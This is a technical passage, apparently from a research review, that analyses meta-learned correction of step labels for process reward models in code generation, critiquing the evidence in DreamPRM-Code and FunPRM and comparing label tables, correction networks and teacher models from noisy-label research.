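One-step unrolling measures how a label changes the PRM after one update. The original objective concerns the PRM at the end of training. If the lower level has a unique minimum, calculus gives the exact derivative there:

$$-\,\nabla^2_{Y,\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}\; H^{-1}\, v$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the lower-level loss with respect to $\theta$, and every term refers to the fully trained PRM. The one-step formula has $\eta$ in the place of $H^{-1}$. The two are related, because for a small enough $\eta$ the inverse can be written as a series:

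$$H^{-1} = \eta\,\big(I + (I - \eta H) + (I - \eta H)^2 + \cdots\big)$$

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) show in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* that, near the minimum, differentiating through the last $K$ training steps amounts to keeping the first $K$ terms of the Neumann series for the inverse Hessian. One-step unrolling therefore keeps only the first term.

In the one-parameter example, the Hessian is 2. A PRM trained to convergence would reproduce its label, so raising the label by 0.1 would raise the final score by 0.1. After one step, the score rises by only 0.02, a fifth of the full effect. Five steps produce 67% of the full effect, and ten steps produce 89%. In this example, the bias affects only the size of the update, and a larger upper-level learning rate could make up for it.

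With more than one parameter, the bias also affects which labels change most. Suppose 100 partial solutions share one feature and a single partial solution has another, and the PRM under-scores one finished solution of each kind by the same amount. In a fully trained linear PRM, each of the 100 labels has a hundredth of the influence on its feature's score, while the single label fully determines the score of the other feature. One-step unrolling adjusts all 101 labels by the same amount, so it overstates the importance of labels for common features relative to labels for rare ones.

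The one-step formula can even move a label in the wrong direction. Suppose a linear PRM with two parameters is trained on two partial solutions, $a$ with features $(1, 0)$ and $b$ with features $(1, 1)$, and under-scores a correct finished solution with features $(0.2, 1)$. Full training would fit the labels $y_a$ and $y_b$ exactly and give the finished solution the score $y_b - 0.8\,y_a$, so $y_a$ should fall to raise that score. The one-step formula instead raises $y_a$, because it uses only the overlap between the features of $a$ and those of the finished solution, which is positive (0.2). It also raises $y_b$ by six times as much, so the combined change still improves the score.

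More generally, Shaban and colleagues prove that even with $K = 1$ the approximate gradient, taken over all the adjustable quantities together, points in a direction that lowers the upper-level loss. The proof requires a lower-level loss with a single well-defined minimum, a run long enough to get near it, and at least as many adjustable quantities as model parameters. A PRM violates the first condition, because the loss of a neural network has many minima. It almost certainly violates the third too, since even its LoRA layers have millions of parameters. The proof also requires that the upper-level loss not depend directly on the adjustable quantities, or not in a way that interferes, and this condition does hold for labels.

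Shaban and colleagues also bound the approximation error, and the bound shrinks exponentially with $K$, a result that *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) restates. The decay can still be slow: in their toy problem, the bound falls by 5% with each additional step and takes about 14 steps to halve, so it gives little assurance at $K = 1$.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They corrupted half of 5,000 training labels for handwritten digits and learned a weight for each example, training a linear classifier for 100 steps per round. Differentiating through only the last step gave a test accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 88.3% for all 100 steps. The F1 score for identifying corrupted examples was 0.85, compared with 0.88, and differentiating through the last five steps was enough to reach 0.88.

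That test still ran the lower level for 100 steps and shortened only the differentiation. One-step unrolling is a harsher approximation because it runs the lower level for only one step. Shaban and colleagues compared the two in another experiment, on recognizing handwritten characters from a single example each. Training for 50 steps and differentiating through only the last gave 97.7% accuracy, while training for just one step gave 96.6%. PRM training probably falls between these cases, because each iteration takes only one step but starts from parameters that all earlier iterations have trained, on labels that change slowly.

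Judging a change by its immediate effect can be badly misleading. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned learning rates by gradient descent. Even when they measured the loss after 100 training steps, the procedure chose learning rates that were several orders of magnitude too small. A small learning rate lowers the loss at once by damping the random fluctuations of training, but it slows longer-term progress. Labels do not control the speed of training in this way, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Judging labels by their immediate effect would risk undervaluing those whose benefit builds up over many steps.

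The evidence on longer unrolling for label correction is mixed. Zheng and colleagues argued that it should matter more for labels than in *DARTS*, because labels act only through the trained model. They tried up to ten steps, using an approximation that reuses the previous meta-gradient to avoid storing a copy of the model for each step. The number of steps made no visible difference at low noise, but more steps gave higher test accuracy when they corrupted labels with a probability above 0.6. Nguyen and Ta instead use a single step in their first-order method, because further steps on noisy labels pull the model toward the noise. Zhang and colleagues also use one step in *DreamPRM-Code* and *FunPRM*, and neither paper compares this with using more steps.

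## Tests of label correction on code generation

Two papers apply this method to PRMs, both from one group at the University of California, San Diego. Zhang and colleagues released *DreamPRM-Code* on 18 December 2025, and *FunPRM* followed in January 2026. Both evaluate the PRM by Best-of-N selection. Selecting programs with the PRM solves more problems overall than the alternatives the group tried. However, the papers report only one measurement of the gain from label correction, which was one additional problem solved out of 131.

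### Unit tests as clean labels, functions as steps

The upper level needs reliable outcomes for finished solutions. In programming, a developer can get them automatically by running each finished program on a private set of unit tests and recording whether it passes. Final answers in mathematics can often be checked automatically too, since the mathematical datasets behind most PRMs come with reference answers, on which their Monte Carlo labels depend. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate programming's advantage for final states when they write that neither intermediate nor final states in mathematics usually allow automatic evaluation. Unit tests are still a stricter check, because a faulty program must produce the right output for every test input, whereas a faulty mathematical solution can reach the one right number by luck.

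Some faulty programs pass all their tests anyway, as the stricter tests for HumanEval showed. On the competition problems of *OJBench* (2025), more test cases also lowered the score of o4-mini, the OpenAI reasoning model that writes the programs in both papers' main experiment. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI judge that looks for inputs on which a program fails. It found such inputs for two programs that had full marks on the well-kept official tests of USACO, an American programming olympiad. One of them ended with an unnecessary loop that was harmless on the official inputs but ran 40 billion times on an input with 200,000 identical entries. If a program like this is in the clean set, its outcome is 1, and the upper level raises the labels of partial programs that the PRM represents similarly.

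Steps are harder to identify than outcomes because code has no natural division into steps. Treating each line as a step takes a lot of compute, since a 40-line program with eight rollouts per step needs 320 completions. Other researchers have placed the steps in a written plan that precedes the code, but this leaves the code itself unscored. Zhang and colleagues ask the policy model to write its program as separate functions and count each function as one step, so a program with three functions needs only 24 completions.

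In their Chain-of-Function prompt, they ask the model to write the main function first and the helper functions after it, without nesting any function inside another. Each function starts with a comment that explains its approach, which gives the model a place to reason. In their example, the choice of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm comes in the main function, the next function implements the algorithm, and the last one builds the graph.

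A partial solution is then the problem plus the first $t$ functions. Since the main function comes first, it calls helpers that do not exist yet. In each rollout, the completing model writes the missing helpers, and the unit tests run on the completed program. The label of the main function therefore estimates how often the model can turn that function into a working program.

This ordering may change the mix of label errors. In a mathematical solution, the model can correct an earlier sentence in a later one, but a bug in the main function stays in the program unless the model defines that function again. Monte Carlo labels for functions could therefore contain fewer false positives than labels for sentences, though neither paper measures this.

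Programs for harder problems tend to have more functions, but o4-mini solved some of the hard problems with a single function. A single-function program has no intermediate steps, so the PRM scores it as an ORM would, and there is no step label to correct.

### Two versions of the method

Both papers use LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new problems from programming contest sites and records when each one appeared. The dates let researchers train on older problems and test on newer ones. *FunPRM* also uses BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks are closer to everyday programming and require calls to functions from 139 libraries.

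| | DreamPRM-Code | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3 billion parameters, with a classification head that outputs the score | 7 billion parameters, score taken from the probabilities of "+" and "−" |
| Adjusted by the upper level | The labels themselves | A stored correction for each Monte Carlo label, with the sum clipped to [0, 1] |
| Models that wrote the training programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-30B, o4-mini (low effort), DeepSeek-Coder |
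| Model that ran the rollouts | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Training problems | 601 from LiveCodeBench (before August 2024) | The same 601, plus 800 from BigCodeBench |
| Test problems | 131 from LiveCodeBench (after 1 February 2025) | The same 131; 454 from LiveCodeBench (after 1 August 2024), which include them; 340 from BigCodeBench |
| Learning rate for labels | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.001 |
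| Batch size | 8 | 16 |
| Candidates per problem | 4 | 8 |

*DreamPRM-Code* describes no separate problems for the clean set, so the finished programs presumably come from the same 601 problems as the partial ones. If so, the upper level favours labels that help the PRM fit outcomes on its own training problems. Outcomes on unseen problems would be a better guide, because the PRM could not fit them by learning quirks of the training problems.

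The papers compare their PRMs with three other ways of choosing a program:

- An ORM, which in *FunPRM* has 7 billion parameters and learns from the finished programs for the same training problems.
- Skywork-PRM, a public 7-billion-parameter PRM for mathematics and code from a different developer.
- Self-Certainty, which needs no reward model. It picks the program for which the policy model's token probabilities were furthest from uniform, meaning that the model was most certain of what it wrote.

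### Results

The main experiment uses o4-mini at its high reasoning setting as the policy model and the 131 most recent problems as the test. The score is the share of problems for which the chosen program passes all tests. Because the papers give percentages for each difficulty level, the underlying counts are easy to recover:

| Method | Easy (of 31) | Medium (of 39) | Hard (of 61) | Total solved | Score (%) |
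|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 31 | 35 | 35 | 101 | 77.1 |
| ORM | 31 | 35 | 38 | 104 | 79.4 |
| FunPRM without function steps | 31 | 35 | 39 | 105 | 80.1 |
| PRM with uncorrected labels | 31 | 36 | 38 | 105 | 80.2 |
| PRM with corrected labels | 31 | 36 | 39 | 106 | 80.9 |

(105 out of 131 is 80.15%, which *FunPRM* prints once as 80.1 and once as 80.2.)

The full method solves five more problems than o4-mini alone, but *DreamPRM-Code* takes o4-mini's score of 77.1 from the public leaderboard. The PRM chose among programs that the group sampled itself using the function prompt, which alone could make o4-mini better or worse at solving problems. Separating the prompt's effect from the PRM's would require the score of a random pick from the same candidates, which the paper does not give.

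In *JURIST*, a later paper from the group, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled four o4-mini programs for each of the same 131 problems, and a random pick among them scored 75.8. From that baseline, the gain in *DreamPRM-Code* would be 5.1 points instead of 3.8. The function prompt may account for some of that larger gain, since nothing indicates that Qin and colleagues used it.

The two papers report identical scores at every difficulty level, both for the corrected PRM and for the uncorrected one, although they describe reward models of different sizes, trained on different data, and different numbers of candidates. This could be a coincidence, because on most of these problems the choice of program makes no difference, or the later paper may have reused the earlier results. In either case, the agreement should not count as a replication.

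*FunPRM* also reports results for four weaker policy models on the larger test sets:

| Policy model | Test set | Policy model alone (%) | Best other selection method (%) | FunPRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LiveCodeBench | 33.1 | 35.4 (ORM) | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 29.3 (Skywork-PRM) | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | LiveCodeBench | 18.0 | 19.4 (Skywork-PRM) | 21.4 |
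| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 16.9 | 18.7 (Skywork-PRM) | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BigCodeBench | 46.3 | 47.1 (Self-Certainty) | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | BigCodeBench | 41.8 | 42.1 (Skywork-PRM) | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | BigCodeBench | 40.9 | 40.7 (Skywork-PRM) | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BigCodeBench | 36.3 | 39.0 (ORM) | 39.7 |

FunPRM comes first in all eight rows. Its lead over the best alternative is often small, such as two problems out of 454 for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench. The largest lead, about 14 problems out of 340, is for DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, where no other selection method did better than the policy model alone. The rows are not independent, because each block of four uses one trained PRM on the same problems, but they are better evidence that the whole system works than the 131-problem test is.

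In a smaller experiment, FunPRM also improved the results of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of easier problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, without further training. In another, three computer science researchers compared FunPRM's programs with ordinary ones. They preferred FunPRM's, finding the correct programs more readable and the incorrect ones easier to fix. That preference probably reflects the function prompt, since the training labels don't affect how the policy model writes.

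### How much the correction contributes

Training the same kind of PRM on the original Monte Carlo labels lowers the score from 80.9 to 80.2, a difference of one hard problem. This is the only comparison in either paper that changes nothing but the labels.

A net difference of one problem is far too small to show that either PRM is better, because chance would often produce it between two equally good PRMs. The natural statistical test takes the problems that only one of the two PRMs solves and checks whether they favour one PRM more than coin flips would. Even if the corrected PRM solved every problem that the uncorrected one solves, it would have to solve at least six more to reach the usual 5% level.

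The effective test set is also smaller than 131 problems, because a selector can only make a difference when some candidates pass and others fail. Qin and colleagues report pass rates for another policy model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, with four candidates per problem. All four passed on 63.4% of problems and at least one passed on 87.0%, so the choice mattered on about 31 problems. The number is probably similar for o4-mini, because a random pick scores almost the same with either model (75.8 and 76.0).

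Qin and colleagues ran their own judges ten times each on these problems, and the standard deviation of the score was between 0.8 and 1.7 points, at least as large as the supposed effect of label correction. The judges' written reasoning differs from run to run, whereas a PRM gives the same programs the same scores every time. But a PRM's result still depends on which programs the policy model wrote and on the randomness of training, and neither paper repeats its experiment to measure this variation.

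Results for Skywork-PRM show how much the candidate programs can affect a score. *FunPRM* reports a score of 78.1 for it with o4-mini on the 131 problems. *JURIST* reports 74.1 for the same public model with the same policy model and problems, which is worse than a random pick. *JURIST* used different candidate programs, and four per problem instead of eight. These differences changed the score by 4 points, about five times the effect of correcting the labels.

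The larger tables have no row for a PRM with uncorrected labels, so they don't isolate the effect of label correction. *FunPRM* nevertheless attributes its model's lead over Skywork-PRM to label correction, but the two models also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the lead. Skywork-PRM was trained on other data, for mathematics as well as code, and without functions as steps. FunPRM was trained on problems from the same two benchmarks used in the test, though not on the test problems themselves.

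The ORM is a closer match to FunPRM because it was trained on the same problems. But besides lacking the corrected labels, it is never given partial programs, and it outputs its score through a classification head. The version of FunPRM without function steps also works as an ORM, but takes its score from the "+" and "−" tokens. It solved 105 of the 131 problems, as many as the PRM with function steps and uncorrected labels. On this evidence, neither function steps nor corrected labels add more than one solved problem.

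Neither paper examines the corrected labels. The Best-of-N score is only indirect evidence of their accuracy, because labels can help a PRM rank finished programs without describing the steps more accurately. In the one-parameter example of the meta-gradient, the labels of a wrong step and a correct step both moved toward the success rate of finished solutions that the PRM represented in the same way. Such labels could improve a PRM's ranking of whole programs without helping it find the faulty function.

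### A sufficient test

The simplest improvement would be to run the missing comparison on *FunPRM*'s existing data. Suppose correction changes the result on 5% of problems, improving it in 60% of those cases and worsening it in the rest. The net gain is then one percentage point. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 190 problems on which the two PRMs differ, or roughly 3,900 problems in all. *FunPRM*'s four weaker policy models and two benchmarks give 3,176 combinations of model and problem. These overlap too much to count as independent, but they would still be far more informative than 131. Each PRM would also need several training runs, and every selector would need to choose from the same stored candidates.

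Extra information could produce a gain even if the correction did nothing. The corrected PRM benefits from the outcomes of finished programs, which the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may not have had. A fair control would add the finished programs and their outcomes to the ordinary training data. Qin and colleagues ran a similar control for a related method, which changes the weights of training examples instead of their labels, and found that simply adding the clean data did not help. It is not known whether this result holds for step labels. Another useful control would use the upper level's additional computation for more rollouts, which would reduce sampling error without meta-learning.

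The labels also need to be tested directly. One could run 256 rollouts instead of eight from each of a few hundred partial programs and check whether the corrected labels are closer to the resulting estimates than the original labels were. For a program with a 50% chance of success, the extra rollouts reduce the standard error from 0.18 to 0.03. This test would show whether the correction removes sampling error, but not whether it removes the labels' dependence on the model that completes the programs, since extra rollouts don't remove that dependence. To test that, programmers would have to read the partial programs and mark the functions that contain a mistake.

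A PRM can be checked directly against human-verified step labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) does this for a neighbouring task, writing tests that expose a bug in a given program. Its PRM agreed with the human-verified labels on 77.1% of a separate set of steps. Measuring this agreement for PRMs trained on corrected and uncorrected labels would be more informative about the correction method than another Best-of-N score.

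### Later results and follow-up work

*DreamPRM-Code* claims state-of-the-art performance on LiveCodeBench and calls o4-mini the strongest existing model. It compares o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which all date from the first half of 2025, and stronger models were available by December. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, which uses a larger set of problems, scores o4-mini at 82.2%, GPT-5 at 85.9% and the November 2025 version of Gemini 3 Pro at 86.4%. On that leaderboard, each of the newer models beat o4-mini with a single program by about as much as the PRM did in the paper by choosing among four.

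The gap is wider for the period from August 2024 to May 2025, which matches the 454-problem test in *FunPRM*. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench 2408* lists o4-mini at 80.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 90.7%. The best result in *FunPRM* on those problems is 36.3%, because *FunPRM* pairs the PRM only with much weaker policy models there.

LiveCodeBench scores have since risen further. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. Scores vary by source. The *LiveCodeBench* page on There's AI For That listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at 93.5% in April 2026, while Vals AI measured 87.5% for a version of the same model. Vals AI no longer tests new models on LiveCodeBench because the leading scores have levelled off. The benchmark leaves little room for a selector to improve the results of today's best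 policy models, so a new test of label correction would need harder problems or weaker policy models.

No independent group appears to have replicated either paper by December 2026. One reason may be that other researchers have no ready-made model to try. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), a paper on guiding language models while they write, searched for code reward models with public weights that can score unfinished programs. It found two, and FunPRM was not one of them. Neither had a declared licence, and one was built for a different kind of task, so the experiments used a mathematics PRM on Python code instead.

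The San Diego group's later work returns to reweighting, which it had already applied to PRMs before *DreamPRM-Code*. The November 2026 version of *JURIST* trains a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that writes out comparisons of programs, and it leaves the labels unchanged. With o4-mini's programs, it scores 81.7 on the 131 problems, or 107 solved, one more than the PRM with corrected labels. Qin and colleagues list FunPRM among earlier methods but do not test it, so JURIST and FunPRM have still not been compared directly on the same candidates.

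## Label tables, correction networks and teachers

The methods in both PRM papers store corrections in a label table, which holds one learnable value for each training label. Earlier methods for noisy labels, most of them for image classification, usually train a correction network instead, a small model that predicts a corrected label from an example and its noisy label. Some versions use a teacher, which is a full second classifier. The designs differ in how many values the upper level has to learn and whether a correction learned on one example helps with another.

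### Designs from image classification

*Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data* (2018) is an early use of meta-learning against label noise, although it does not correct labels. It takes a trial step on deliberately randomized labels and trains the classifier to still agree with a teacher afterward. The teacher is a running average of the classifier's past parameters. Leaving out the second derivatives made almost no difference to this method, although a similar shortcut failed when Nguyen and Ta tried it on label correction. The upper level of the 2018 method adjusts the classifier's parameters, which affect the loss directly.

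Meta Label Correction, the method of Zheng and colleagues, introduced the correction network in its usual form. For an example $x_i$ with noisy label $\hat y_i$, the corrected label is

$$y_i = g_\omega\big(h(x_i),\, \hat y_i\big)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the feature vector from the classifier's last layer and $\omega$ are the network's parameters. The output is a probability for every class. The classifier takes a trial step on the corrected labels, and the chain rule carries the clean-set loss back to the network:

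$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial \omega} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}}{\partial y_i}\; \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \omega}$$

The first factor is the meta-gradient of a single label, which is also used to update that label's entry in a label table. A correction network therefore learns from the same signals as a table but pools them across examples.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method with uniform noise, which redraws a label at random from all classes, and with flipped noise, which changes it to a different class. Its accuracy, averaged over both kinds and ten noise levels, was 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and 53.7% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. A simpler method, which uses the clean set to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others, reached 86.6% and 50.5%. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs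 with error-prone labels taken from the accompanying text, Zheng and colleagues' method reached 75.8% and the simpler one 73.7%.

Wu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Purify Noisy Labels via Meta Soft Label Corrector*, gave the corrector far less to work with. It never sees the image or its features. At training step $t$, it mixes the given label $\hat y$, its own previous corrected label $\tilde y^{(t-1)}$ and the classifier's current prediction $f^{(t)}$:

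$$\tilde y^{(t)} = \lambda\, \hat y + (1-\lambda)\big(\mu\, \tilde y^{(t-1)} + (1-\mu)\, f^{(t)}\big)$$

One tiny network computes $\lambda$ from the loss between the prediction and the given label, and another computes $\mu$ from the loss between the prediction and the previous corrected label. A one-step meta-gradient trains both. On CIFAR, correction starts only after 80 of the 120 passes through the data, to avoid mixing in predictions from a poor classifier.

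The tests used uniform noise and a more realistic kind that confuses similar classes, such as trucks with cars. With 40% uniform noise, the corrected labels were 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 84.0% on CIFAR-100. Learning $\mu$ added little, since the best fixed values gave 94.2% and 83.3%. The method scored 74.0% on Clothing1M, less than Zheng and colleagues report. This may be because two examples with the same losses receive the same mixing weights, even if one has a wrong label and the other is merely hard.

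*Learning to Rectify for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2021) rescales the classifier's prediction instead of changing the label. A network takes the classifier's logits and the noisy label, and outputs a probability distribution over vectors. During training, the logits are multiplied by a vector sampled from this distribution before they are compared with the label.

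Taraday and Baskin (2023), in *Enhanced Meta Label Correction for Coping with Label Corruption*, objected that the correctors of Zheng and of Wu depend on the classifier they are meant to help. If the classifier has learned the noise, its features and predictions reflect the noise too, and the corrector is likely to confirm the wrong labels. Their teacher has its own feature extractor and makes its own prediction $q(x)$. A small gate then decides how much to trust the given label:

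$$y = w\,\hat y + (1-w)\,q(x), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

The teacher learns from the meta-gradient and directly from the clean set. During this direct training, Taraday and Baskin corrupt half the labels in each clean batch and train the gate to recognize which ones they changed.

Taraday and Baskin also replaced the approximate meta-gradient with an exact one. For each example, the large matrix of second derivatives factors into two matrices of first derivatives, one for the classifier and one for the teacher. The software first computes how the classifier's log-probabilities change as its parameters move along $v$, the gradient of the clean-set loss, and then passes the result back through the teacher. This takes about three times the computation of an ordinary backward pass. The same method would suit step labels. Under squared error, the first computation gives the rate at which a PRM's score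 changes along $v$, which *FunPRM* estimates from a small shift of the parameters. The exact version needs no shift, so it avoids the risk of bfloat16 rounding erasing it. For several training steps, they use an approximation that gives older steps less weight and stores a copy of the classifier for each step.

With 90% uniform noise, the single-step version reached 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 54.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.9% and 14.2% for Meta Label Correction. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 91.8%, slightly below Meta Label Correction's 92.6%. On Clothing1M, it beat the previous best result by 1.52 points and halved the time per pass through the data. The large gains probably have other causes besides the new gradient, because the teacher also trains directly on clean labels, and the artificial corruption proved crucial in the ablation.

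Tu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Decoupled Meta Label Purifier*, also from 2023, optimized the two levels at separate times, after finding that optimizing the classifier and the labels together gave worse results for both. Their method first learns image features without labels, then freezes them and corrects the labels, and only then trains the final classifier. The published code takes saved features and noisy labels as input, and other methods can train on the purified labels it produces. Tu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on artificial and real noise, especially when most labels are wrong.

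Freezing the features makes the lower level easy to solve. If the matrix $\Phi$ has one row of features per noisy example and $Y$ contains the labels, the best linear predictor under squared error is

$$W^*(Y) = (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top Y$$

provided that the inverse exists. The clean-set loss is then an explicit function of the labels, and its exact derivative requires no unrolled training steps. In the earlier example with two partial solutions, one-step unrolling raised the label $y_a$ although full training called for lowering it. The least-squares derivative has the correct sign.

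### Conflicting gradients and separate reliabilities

More recent methods aim to make label correction less compute-intensive or more robust. *Meta Label Correction with Generalization Regularizer* uses a gradient-based score that takes little compute to find suspect labels, and adds a regularizer to both the corrector and the main model. EBOMLC, the 2026 method of Nguyen and Ta, keeps Zheng and colleagues' network but does not differentiate through training.

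EBOMLC treats the lower level as a constraint. Let $F$ be the loss on the clean set, and let $Q$ be the amount by which one more training step would reduce the classifier's loss on the corrected noisy data. A small $Q$ means that the classifier has almost finished learning from the current labels. At each iteration, both models move against the combined gradient

$$\nabla F + \xi\,\beta\,\nabla Q$$

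The coefficient $\beta$ is there to keep $Q$ falling, and the constant $\xi = 0.5$ reduces the influence of the noisy data. The method requires only first derivatives.

The difficulty is that the clean and noisy data can pull the correction network in opposite directions. The standard formula for the coefficient is

$$\beta = \max\!\left(\delta - \frac{\nabla F^\top \nabla Q}{\lVert \nabla Q \rVert^2},\; 0\right)$$

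with $\delta = 0.25$ and gradients that cover the parameters of both models. Suppose $\lVert \nabla Q \rVert^2 = 1$, the classifier's part of the inner product is 0, and the correction network's part is $-0.3$ because its two gradients conflict. Then $\beta$ rises from 0.25 to 0.55, and the noisy data gain influence over the network just when the clean data oppose them. Nguyen and Ta compute the inner product in the numerator from the classifier's parameters alone, which keeps $\beta$ at 0.25.

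Nguyen and Ta also changed the clean-set loss, which gave the correction network no gradient in their failed first attempt. In EBOMLC, the prediction for a clean example is a mixture of 20% classifier output and 80% correction-network output, so the correction network learns from clean labels directly. But it also receives the clean label as an input, so it can do well by copying it. Nguyen and Ta see this as an advantage because the network learns to leave correct labels alone. They report that the original Meta Label Correction network struggled to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, which is roughly the share of labels that were already correct. Copying does not teach a network to repair a wrong label, though, a problem that the artificial corruption in Taraday and Baskin's method addresses more directly.

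On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, EBOMLC scored 89.6%, compared with 86.1% for Meta Label Correction, in less than half the training time. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, EBOMLC scored 35.4% and Meta Label Correction 15.6%. The simpler method based on class confusions took a third of EBOMLC's time and did better than EBOMLC on CIFAR-100 at low noise. EBOMLC also has several constants to set by hand. With 80% noise, raising the classifier's share of the mixture from 20% to 80% caused test accuracy to collapse.

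Mao, Peng and Gu (2026), in *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, address a different restriction. Methods that mix a given label with the model's prediction usually make the two weights sum to one, so less trust in the label means more trust in the prediction, even when both are wrong. Mao and colleagues give each source its own weight. For example $i$, with $p_i$ as the class that the model currently considers most likely, the training loss is

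$$a_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i), \hat y_i\big) + b_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i), p_i\big)$$

To find the weights, the method sets $a_i$ and $b_i$ to zero and computes how the clean-set loss would change if each rose slightly. If increasing a source's weight would lower the loss, the source gets a weight proportional to that effect. If it would raise the loss, the source gets zero. The method then rescales all the weights in the batch to sum to the batch size. It repeats the calculation from scratch for every batch, so it stores no corrections.

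With cross-entropy or squared error, the two-part loss has the same gradient as a loss on the single label $(a_i\hat y_i + b_i p_i)/(a_i + b_i)$ with weight $a_i + b_i$. If $\hat y_i = 0.25$, $p_i = 1$, $a_i = 0.2$ and $b_i = 0.6$, the label becomes 0.81 and the example has weight 0.8. If $a_i$ and $b_i are both a tenth as large, the label is the same but the weight falls to 0.08. Separate reliabilities can therefore both correct a label and reweight its example.

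The full method averaged 94.1% over five noise settings on CIFAR-10, against 93.4% for the next best. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors, it scored 84.3% against 81.5%. The method also uses the weights to decide how to blend pairs of images and which images to represent as similar. No two runs in the ablation differ only in whether the two weights are separate, so the benefit of separating them is unclear. At 90% noise, the average weight fell to its lower limit and learning stalled.

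### Twenty labels with the same error

Suppose twenty partial programs in a training set each consist of a correct main function that calls a helper to merge overlapping intervals. The model that runs the rollouts usually writes this helper incorrectly because it mishandles intervals that only touch. Each main function therefore gets a soft label of 0.25 when it should get 1. Suppose also that the clean set pushes all twenty labels upward and each update to a label adds 0.05, so each label needs 15 updates to reach 1.

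In a table, each of the twenty entries needs its own 15 updates, or 300 in all. If the training set has 10,000 labels and the batch size is 16, a given label comes up about once every 625 iterations, so its 15 updates take about 9,400 iterations. A correction network could learn one shared adjustment for main functions that call this helper. One of the twenty appears about every 31 iterations, so 15 updates take about 470. The shared adjustment also averages the random variation in the meta-gradients over more examples. When a twenty-first program of the same kind is added, the network corrects its label immediately, while a table has to start again from 0.25.

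Sharing can also make some labels worse. If five of the twenty main functions don't sort the intervals first, their labels should fall, but a network that responds only to the call to the helper raises them with the rest. A table has separate entries for these five, so it can correct them separately, but only if the PRM already represents the faulty functions differently.

The designs also differ greatly in size. The parameter counts below follow from the published layer sizes, for CIFAR-10 with 49,000 noisy images:

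| Design | Learned values | Inputs | Can correct new examples | When values change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label table | 490,000 (one per image and class) | None | No | When the example is in the batch |
| Network of Zheng and colleagues, also in EBOMLC | About 18,000 | Features and given label | Yes | At every upper-level update |
| Corrector of Wu and colleagues | About 600 | Two losses | Yes, with the classifier's predictions | At every upper-level update |
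| Teacher of Taraday and Baskin | A second classifier and a gate | Image and given label | Yes | At every upper-level update |
| Weights of Mao and colleagues | None stored | Current batch and clean examples | Only by computing new weights | Recomputed for every batch |

Zhang and colleagues chose a table for *FunPRM* because coding datasets are typically small and an overparameterized network could overfit them. This is a reasonable objection to a large network, but it does not apply to a small one. A table for 10,000 step labels has 10,000 parameters. A network like that of Zheng and colleagues that takes the 3,584-component features of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as input would have about 230,000, even with narrow hidden layers. But a single linear layer on the same features would have about 3,600, and a corrector with 600 parameters would be smaller still, so both would have fewer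 parameters than the table.

Overfitting also depends on how much clean data there is. On CIFAR-10, a table would have 490 free values for each of the 1,000 clean labels, and could probably fit the clean labels in many ways that leave the noisy ones wrong. In *FunPRM*, every program supplies one clean outcome, and a program with three functions adds only two table entries, so the risk of overfitting is much lower.

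The number of updates per entry is a tighter limit. *FunPRM*'s 20,000 batches of 16 contain 320,000 labels in total. *FunPRM* does not give the size of its table, but each entry would get about 32 updates over the whole run if there were 10,000 entries, and about three if there were 100,000. So few updates limit both overfitting and correction.

Some evidence suggests that a network's corrections carry over to new examples. Zheng and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 test images, which the network had not seen in training, with a flip probability of 0.6. On average, the network kept the correct labels and moved the wrong ones toward the true class. But the new errors followed the same pattern as the training errors, and a network trained on the mistakes of one completing model might miscorrect labels from a stronger one. For PRMs, correcting labels on new examples matters mainly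 to developers who keep adding training data, since the finished PRM scores new solutions without a corrector.

### From classes to scores

Most of these designs assume that a label names a class, so the corrector has to find the right class among several. A step label is instead a single number that can be too high or too low by varying amounts, and the corrector only has to adjust it. With eight rollouts, a soft label has nine possible values, so the network could still look up an embedding for each, or it could take the number itself as input. It would only need to output one value between 0 and 1 instead of a probability for every class.

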